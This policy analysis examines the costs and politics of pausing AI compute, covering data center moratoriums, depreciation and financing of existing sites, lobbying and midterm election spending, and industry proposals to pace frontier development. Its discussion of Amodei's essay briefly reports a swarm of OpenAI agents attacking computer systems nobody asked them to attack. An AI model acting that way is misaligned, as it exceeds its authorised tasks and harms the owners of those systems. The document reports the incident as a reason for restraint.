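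The conditions for ending the moratorium also serve several purposes. If scientists solved the safety problem, construction would still have to wait for laws on wages and electricity bills. If Congress passed a weak approval system along with generous labor provisions, construction could resume with the danger largely unaddressed. This is one reason safety advocates disagree about data center bans. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI oppose them.

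The two campaigns could still help each other. A freeze on construction would leave companies less idle capacity to use if a later training pause collapsed, and would give inspectors fewer sites to cover. The freeze would also slow the growth of the industry that would lobby against stricter limits.

### Whether blocked compute moves elsewhere

Some blocked projects are moved or revised. Tract moved its project to another site in the same area. DC Blox withdrew a 50 MW project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and three months later proposed a smaller building on the same property, farther from homes. Large companies also have several sites to choose from. QTS gave up the Virginia campus but is building one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that Epoch AI expects to be among the largest AI sites in the world.

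These cases do not show how often blocked projects move elsewhere or how much of their capacity they keep when they do. Data Center Watch's first report left the effectiveness of opposition for future research. Blocking a site has almost no effect on total compute if chips are the bottleneck, because the chips go into another building, but it delays the chips' use if buildings and power are the bottleneck.

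Data center buildings appear to be in short supply in the United States. Only 1.4 percent of the space in the main North American markets was vacant in mid-2026, and customers had already leased 80 percent of the capacity under construction. Late deliveries have also held back Microsoft's spending. Opponents who delay a well-advanced project therefore probably reduce the available compute for a while.

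That reduction would have to be very large to have a lasting effect. The world's total compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If opposition prevented a tenth of the compute that would otherwise be added in a year, the total would instead grow by a factor of 3.07, and at the usual rate it would make up the difference in about three weeks. Delays also have many causes besides opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, while the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. SemiAnalysis confirms that delays and cancellations are happening but disputes the claim that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 is late.

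A state moratorium, like a local one, leaves developers free to build elsewhere. Those that wanted to build in New York can look to other states, although opposition has made that harder. New York has none of the world's five largest AI sites and none of Stargate's seven American sites. Each new moratorium also gives neighboring places a reason to adopt their own, as Superior and Harpersville did when developers started looking nearby.

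A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, because the United States has about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's advanced AI clusters. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that investment would move to allies such as Canada and Australia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of what a delay would cost the United States support the general point. But the bill's export ban is meant to prevent this. For example, American companies could not send chips to Canada for an AI data center unless Canada passed similar laws. Its success would depend on how well the United States could enforce it on chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to other countries.

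Residents of other countries may resist data centers too. Data Center Watch now follows campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. The most reliable alternative sites would be in countries where the government can overrule local objections, such as the UAE, and American inspectors would have less access there.

### Whether local opposition helps build support for limits

Advocates of compute limits have reason to welcome these campaigns. They have organized 843 groups in 49 states, drawn in members of both parties, and shown politicians that opposing some of the world's richest companies can be popular. A petition against a Tennessee project gathered more than 500,000 signatures. By mid-2026, 30 state legislatures had introduced or adopted measures on where data centers go or how much power and water they use. Officials who study these projects also learn who owns them and how much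 power they need, which a compute regulator would want to know.

This support may not carry over to a limit on AI. Data Center Watch finds little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. Much of the opposition is also open to compromise. The seven companies that signed the White House pledge to pay for their own power are trying to address complaints about bills, and operators promote closed-loop cooling to reduce water use. Tract and DC Blox tried to satisfy their opponents by changing where the buildings would go. Compensation would work less well on people who object to noise, the loss of farmland or AI itself, so it would probably shrink the movement but not end it.

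Local opposition could also make compute harder to oversee. A developer that loses a vote in a well-organized county may move to a county with fewer staff and weaker rules, or build several sites just under New York's 50 MW threshold instead of one large campus. Satellites could still find sites of that size, but inspectors would have to monitor, for example, ten sites instead of one, possibly under ten different local governments.

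New York will be an early test of how much of the opposition is about AI itself. The state's study covers the grid, water, air and host communities, and developers that meet the resulting standards will presumably be able to build again. Opponents who still want to block data centers because of how the chips might be used will need a separate law.

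## What a pause would cost the owners of existing data centers

When local opponents stop a data center, they usually do so before its developer has paid for much of it. A pause on AI development would also affect sites that are already full of chips. People who think the buildout has made a pause less likely cite the money already spent on such sites.

### Sunk costs and future income

Taken literally, the argument is an example of the sunk cost fallacy. The $38 billion a company has already spent on a site is gone whether or not it runs the site, so the spending is no reason to keep the chips on.

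The argument is stronger if it starts from the low cost of running chips that are already installed. Suppose a company expects a site to bring in $50 billion over its life, and to cost $38 billion to build and $5 billion to run. If a government bans the site before construction, the company loses an expected profit of $7 billion. If the ban comes after construction, the company also loses the $38 billion it has already spent, for a total of $45 billion. The buildout has therefore greatly increased what owners could lose.

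That loss still depends on what the chips can earn in the future. If demand collapsed and the same site could bring in only $10 billion, a ban would cost the owner $5 billion. The owner's stake also shrinks as the chips age, unless the owner keeps buying new ones. A government that wanted to compensate owners would need to estimate their future income, which is much harder than looking up what they paid.

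### Six idle months

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower, typically $30 billion. Epoch AI applies the same figures to every site, although real costs vary with the chips, negotiated prices, local wages and taxes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

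If servers last five years, each gigawatt uses up $5.2 billion of equipment a year, or $2.6 billion in six months. Epoch AI tracked 15.7 GW of IT power in late November 2026, so six idle months at those sites would use up about $41 billion. The result depends on how long servers last:

| Assumed server life | Six idle months, per gigawatt | Six idle months, 15.7 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.3bn | $68bn |
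| 4 years | $3.3bn | $51bn |
| 5 years | $2.6bn | $41bn |
| 6 years | $2.2bn | $34bn |
| 8 years | $1.6bn | $26bn |

Buildings add little to the cost. Even if the whole $12 billion per gigawatt wore out over 20 years, a six-month pause would use up only $0.3 billion of it. Epoch AI's sites hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so the $41 billion for five-year servers would become around $90 billion worldwide if the other chips cost about the same per unit of compute. The $41 billion is modest by the industry's standards, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much in 18 days at their third-quarter rate.

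However, these figures cover only depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over its working life. Lost profit could be much larger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips implies revenue of nearly $12 billion per gigawatt over six months, more than four times the depreciation. Across 15.7 GW that would be almost $190 billion, although older chips probably bring in less. The owners would save only about $340 million per gigawatt on electricity, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Adding the depreciation to the lost revenue would count the chips twice, because owners pay for the chips out of that revenue.

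The loss could also be smaller than the depreciation. AI chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, so if a pause stopped chip production too, idle chips would keep more of their value. Some customers would postpone their work rather than cancel it. An owner might lose nothing for a while if its tenant had to keep paying rent for chips it could not use.

### Who loses under each kind of limit

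Shutting down every chip is the most expensive kind of pause, and most proposals are less strict. Who loses money depends on the type of limit.

| Limit | Main losers | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| All chips idle | Chip owners, their tenants and customers | Almost nobody in the industry |
| No frontier training | Developers that investors value for their future models | Customers, and developers below the limit |
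| No new sites | Builders, their lenders and fast-growing AI developers | Owners of existing sites |
| No new chips | Chip companies and owners of empty buildings | Owners of installed chips |

The cost of a ban on frontier training depends on how developers divide their compute, which few of them publish. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, AI-generated training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably higher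 than their share of the spending.

Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information, which indicates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference to serve customers. R&D was about 60 percent of the total. If final training runs are 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute, they make up 6 to 14 percent of a frontier developer's compute spending. The five largest developers use at most about half of the world's AI compute, so a ban on their final training runs alone would end the current use of only 3 to 7 percent of the world's total. A ban on all their R&D could affect up to 30 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different companies and years.

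Anthropic's figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives a total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion, which would leave almost three-quarters for everything else. But Herrera and Kahn also give $9.7 billion for R&D computing alone, which is more than that total, so the two figures must cover different things.

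Inference takes up a larger share of AI compute worldwide. The investment firm Activant Capital, in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), puts it at about two-thirds, up from one-third in 2023. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and by outside estimates in mid-2025, about half of Meta's chips were used to recommend posts and ads, as Epoch AI notes. Google and Meta would therefore lose less from a training ban than OpenAI or Anthropic.

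Chips that stopped training could serve customers instead. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. If Anthropic had moved all its R&D compute to inference in 2025, it could have served about two and a half times as much demand. Prices would probably have fallen, but few of the chips would have stayed idle for long.

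The developers would lose more in expected growth than in current income. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing. He thinks the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors who bought shares on that basis could lose a great deal under a training ban, even if profits from existing models rose for a while. Developers below the limit would also have time to catch up and compete on price.

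A ban on new sites would hurt companies that rely on capacity nobody has built yet. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Chip companies could keep selling replacement chips to existing sites but would lose sales to new ones.

A ban on new chips would also cut suppliers' revenue. Hyperscalers' spending is revenue for Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), and about two-thirds of a site's price goes to servers and networks, according to Epoch AI's cost model. Companies that had rented buildings before buying chips would be hurt too. Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", so it could end up paying rent on data centers with no chips in them.

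### How a cap could make existing chips more valuable

Buyers already pay extra for scarce compute, and a limit on new sites or new chips would make it scarcer. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to compute it had bought at short notice. That compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought through its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

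Suppose a cap raised rents by 30 percent, about as much as they rose in the first months of 2026. A 1 GW site that earns $2 billion a month would then earn an extra $600 million a month. After 20 months, the owner would have made back the $12 billion in revenue it lost in a six-month shutdown.

Contracts determine which companies would get this money. If an owner has rented out its chips for years at a fixed price, the tenant benefits from the scarcity until the contract ends. SpaceXAI, which rents chips to Anthropic, could benefit sooner. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's chips by 2029, but that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a cap made compute scarce, SpaceXAI could then threaten to cancel unless Anthropic paid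 more.

The largest owners might still prefer to keep building. Sales grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google's cloud business in the year to the third quarter, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. A cap would give these companies higher prices but slower growth. Companies that own many chips and do not plan to buy many more are more likely to support a cap.

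Owners who favored a cap would need a government to impose it, because competitors who agree to restrict supply risk breaking antitrust law. In September, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast.

### How companies pay for the buildout

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before it invests. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026 the five hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23 percent. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives finds that it did so in the second quarter.

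In the third quarter, free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Google's parent, Alphabet, and −$2.1 billion at Meta, Yicai reports. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, so the four together spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and the cost of stocking TPUs for sale. Amazon's free cash flow has changed fastest, from $1.2 billion over the 12 months to March, according to The Next Web (2026), to −$42 billion over the 12 months to September.

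The companies remain profitable, because capital spending uses up cash immediately but reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. S&P Global Ratings expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, taken together, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites an analyst at Arete Research who expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. The $1.8 trillion figure looks low, since the companies' guidance for 2026 and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 add up to nearly that much in two years.

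Outside investors increasingly cover the difference. The hyperscalers have turned to debt, new shares and large-scale leasing, according to FactSet (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and its supplier Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

AI developers have shorter financial records, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Funds managed by Apollo, a large private lender, led the deal. The investors lend to a company that exists only to buy the racks of chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans.

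| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6.0bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall for the senior lenders, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders are repaid last and have no such protection.

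The buildings have separate loans. Companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a data center company, will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. If Anthropic's TPUs fill all 1.43 GW, the debt on the chips and buildings together would be about $35 billion per gigawatt, close to the full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model.

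Anthropic has also made $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments for compute, about half of it through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $214 billion of this is in agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. The other $682 billion is firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Zinner explains that Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

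### Which obligations a pause would trigger

A ban that covered only frontier training would leave most of these payments in place, but also most of the revenue. Anthropic could use the chips it already rents to serve customers and pay its suppliers from the proceeds. It would get into difficulty only if prices fell too far or customers lost interest in models that no longer improved.

In a complete shutdown, revenue would stop but many bills would continue. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it could probably survive six idle months. But the payments rise to an average of roughly $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, and a shutdown of several years would probably bankrupt it unless its suppliers agreed to new terms.

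A government ban might excuse some payments. If the ban stopped Amazon from supplying compute, Anthropic could argue that it owed nothing for that period, which would leave Amazon with the loss. Much would depend on the force majeure clauses, like the one Oracle invoked in New Mexico. Anthropic would have a weaker argument for withholding payment on leased racks it had already received. Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, and require it to pay for fuel with no cap.

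A shutdown could also cut off some of the financing that suppliers have offered Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can delay part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its financing as Anthropic reaches milestones for new capacity. A pause could therefore reduce both Anthropic's income and its ability to borrow.

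If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could normally sell the racks, which are their collateral, to another AI company. In a shutdown nobody could use the racks, so Broadcom would have to cover more of the debt, and the junior lenders could lose most of their money. The losses would then reach the insurers and investment funds that lend to such projects.

Under a ban on new sites, much of the loss would fall on developers and their lenders. Anthropic, for example, can cancel the parts of its Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered, so a ban might release it from some commitments. At Lake Mariner, one of the five Fluidstack sites, the project companies borrowed $3.2 billion before construction. Google's promise to support the rent takes effect only when the lease on each building begins, so a ban during construction would leave the lenders with an unfinished building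 and a claim on its developer, TeraWulf.

A ban on new chips would limit the damage from the TPU deal, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If deliveries stopped before then, Anthropic would have less to repay, though it would still have to pay for any completed buildings waiting for chips.

### Lock-in and the chance of a downturn

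These debts and contracts make a long, complete shutdown very expensive and give lenders, as well as chip owners, a reason to oppose one. They are a much weaker objection to a training ban that lets owners keep earning money from their chips. A government could also announce a limit on new sites early enough for companies to stop signing leases that depend on those sites.

The same debts could slow the buildout without any policy. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although weak advertising sales contributed. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, describes a sharp fall in Meta's shares after results that at first looked strong. *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and need it to earn enough to repay the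 debt. It also raises the question of what would happen if the cost of inference fell 100-fold before the equipment had earned back its cost.

AI developers are exposed because they have made more commitments than their customers have. Herrera and Kahn report that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. By June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

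Epoch AI nevertheless argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in similar ways through 2028. But this evidence comes from one fast-growing company in a good market. The loans also depended on backing from Broadcom and Google, and Google's cash flow has since turned negative.

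A downturn would mostly stop new construction. Because chips cost so little to run, an owner in financial trouble would keep using them, and so would a lender that took over a bankrupt site. Epoch AI notes that the world's compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Training runs could become cheaper as chip rents fell. The slowdown would end as soon as investors regained confidence.

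A downturn could still make a deliberate limit easier to adopt, because owners would lose less revenue by switching off chips that were earning less. But a government already dealing with bankruptcies might not want to cause more. Owners with spare chips and falling rents would have the strongest reason to support a cap on new capacity.

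## Economic weight, lobbying and the politics of a limit

The owners and lenders who would lose money under a pause can prevent one only if governments listen to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described their influence in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 episode of John Collison's podcast. Collison asked whether the bigger risk was that regulation would slow AI down and deprive people of its benefits. Amodei said that stopping the technology was not possible, partly because rival countries would carry on and partly because "I have many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

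"Trillions" must include the companies' market value or planned spending, since the four largest spenders were then investing at a rate of about $450 billion a year. Their investment could affect policy through its contribution to growth, savings and jobs, or money spent on lobbying and elections, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### How much growth depends on data centers

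Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data center building has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Epoch AI's figure is what companies spend, while Furman's is how much more the US economy produces than it would have without the boom. GDP counts only domestic production, so importing a $1 million server adds $1 million to investment but subtracts the same amount as an import, leaving GDP unchanged.

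| Furman's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Total spending on data centers and their equipment | About 2.5% |
| Part above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| Imports within that part | About 1% |
| Effect of the buildout on GDP | About 0.3% |
| Effect including the rise in share prices | About 0.6% |

Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports, including close to 90 percent of spending on computers but about 10 percent of spending on construction. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or about 0.3 percent. The Federal Reserve's economic model, which also accounts for changes in interest rates and consumer spending, gives about the same result.

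*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's calculation that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centers and related technology. Unless such a calculation also removes the matching imports, it counts machines made abroad toward the buildout's contribution to growth. The 0.1 percent is also a growth rate over six months, while the 0.3 percent is the total effect on GDP after about two years. A politician who knew only the 0.1 percent figure might well expect a cap on construction to cause a recession.

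Furman's newer simulation does not support that fear. In the simulation, if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman warns that this result comes from a single model. The simulation also excludes any productivity gains from AI, so it would understate the economic loss from switching off services that businesses already use.

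If companies keep building, a limit on compute would cost more to adopt in 2028 than it would earlier. In Furman's simulation, the buildout adds about 0.45 percent to GDP by the end of 2028 if spending levels off at the rate expected for the end of this year, and 0.7 percent if it keeps growing. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year.

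For now, foreign manufacturers would bear most of the direct loss from a halt in construction. The gross spending still matters politically because all of it is revenue for suppliers, who can lobby. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the chips and memory, would have a strong interest in the terms of any limit.

### Savings, jobs and taxes

Share prices matter about as much to the economy as data center construction does. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, explains that when people's shares rise, they spend some of the gain. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Many Americans own shares in these companies without having chosen them, through pension funds and retirement accounts that track the whole market. Announcing a strict limit could reduce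 their savings within hours, long before any change appeared in GDP.

This gives elected officials a reason to be cautious, but the interests of savers depend on the type of limit. If a government stopped new construction, a pension fund that owns shares in both chip suppliers and data center owners could lose on the suppliers and gain on the owners. Investors have begun to expect limits. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, the morning after the November 2026 midterm elections, Goldman Sachs warned clients about short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. Share prices that already reflect some chance of a limit would fall less if one were adopted.

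The argument from jobs is weaker. Furman estimates that the buildout alone has lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point, or roughly 170,000 people. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, also finds small and mixed effects on the labor market. It reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so few employers outside the industry would yet have much reason to fight a limit on it.

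Some industries might benefit from a limit. The boom has pushed up the price of memory chips, and Furman expects it to raise interest rates, which would hurt homebuilding. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22 percent. Furman does not attribute all of this decline to data centers, but companies that build factories have little reason to defend the data center boom.

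In the midterms, candidates from both parties campaigned on the jobs that AI might eliminate, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm WilmerHale.

Local governments have a more direct stake because a county can collect property tax on a data center. But many states have given up some tax revenue to attract developers, and a state that grants large exemptions has less to lose if construction stops.

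### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies spend little on federal lobbying relative to their size. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million and Nvidia $1.9 million, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both records. Meta's lobbying spending was about 0.03 percent of its capital spending that quarter.

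These figures do not measure access to officials. Transformer also reports that President Trump cited a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the reasons for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. If Huang can influence the president on a matter unrelated to chips, Nvidia can presumably also get a hearing on chip policy.

Election spending is easier to trace. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6. Of that, $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter regulation and $27.9 million from groups that oppose it.

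| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state rules | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
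| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

AI money funded both Leading the Future and its opponents in the Public First network. The venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

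The two main networks spent most heavily in the primaries, a total of $50.7 million. Of that, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. One of them, Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen, said the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. The buildout had made candidates wary of accepting campaign help funded by the fortunes it created.

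Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, and Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim says this was the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina, both of which it lost. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

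Public First has an interest in that interpretation, and the results are weaker evidence of AI money's influence than they seem. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The perfect record of the two groups in the table's last row is also slightly inflated, because both targeted the same senator, Jon Husted of Ohio.

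Another widely quoted total is the $250 million spent by the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs, about $170 million of which was crypto money (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). White argues that these groups have influence in Congress largely because lawmakers fear them, and that the losses have weakened that fear.

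The industry could afford to try again on a much larger scale. In under an hour, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put as much into capital projects as all the AI super PACs spent on the election. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

### What the election changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about chip exports, military uses and how developers test their models.

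Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. Hashim thinks it decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates AI's effect, since voters can call several issues major and would often have chosen the same party anyway.

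Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027, with safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Strict liability for developers and data center moratoriums may also be possible. President Trump would still have to sign it. With 55 senators, the Democrats would need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign but says nothing about him is certain.

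None of the laws Hashim expects first would cap compute. A moratorium would restrict only data center construction. Mandatory approval could provide some of the information a cap needs, because an agency that approves large models has to know who is training them and on which chips.

WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. That is sensible legal advice, but it could discourage developers from promising to slow down.

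### Developers that ask for a slower pace

Some of the clearest support for slowing down comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support verification tools. Many of the signers probably had money at stake, since employees of AI companies often own shares in their employers. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a data center idle, and the signers do not control their employers' budgets.

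Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. It proposes that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Some agreements between companies would need government support to be legal.

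This was a considerable change from the interview a year earlier, and it came after the world's stock of AI chips had grown severalfold. Access to more compute had not made Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, less willing to ask for restraint, but he was not asking for a halt. According to the September essay, developers would keep their commercial advantage under pacing, and the United States would keep its lead.

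On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the same page, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

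The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on the technology, with a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Six weeks has such a small effect largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can improve its methods in that time and then train a better model when the run begins.

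The delay probably also cost Anthropic little. The company was short of compute, so it could serve customers or carry out experiments with the chips intended for the run. Its obligations to suppliers and the amount of compute it planned to acquire did not change.

Amodei wants the government to go further and apply the same rules to competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version.

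Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up. Both waiting periods would therefore delay automation more than the delayed training run would. They would also let a developer sell the new model during the wait, which makes them easier for a heavily invested company to accept.

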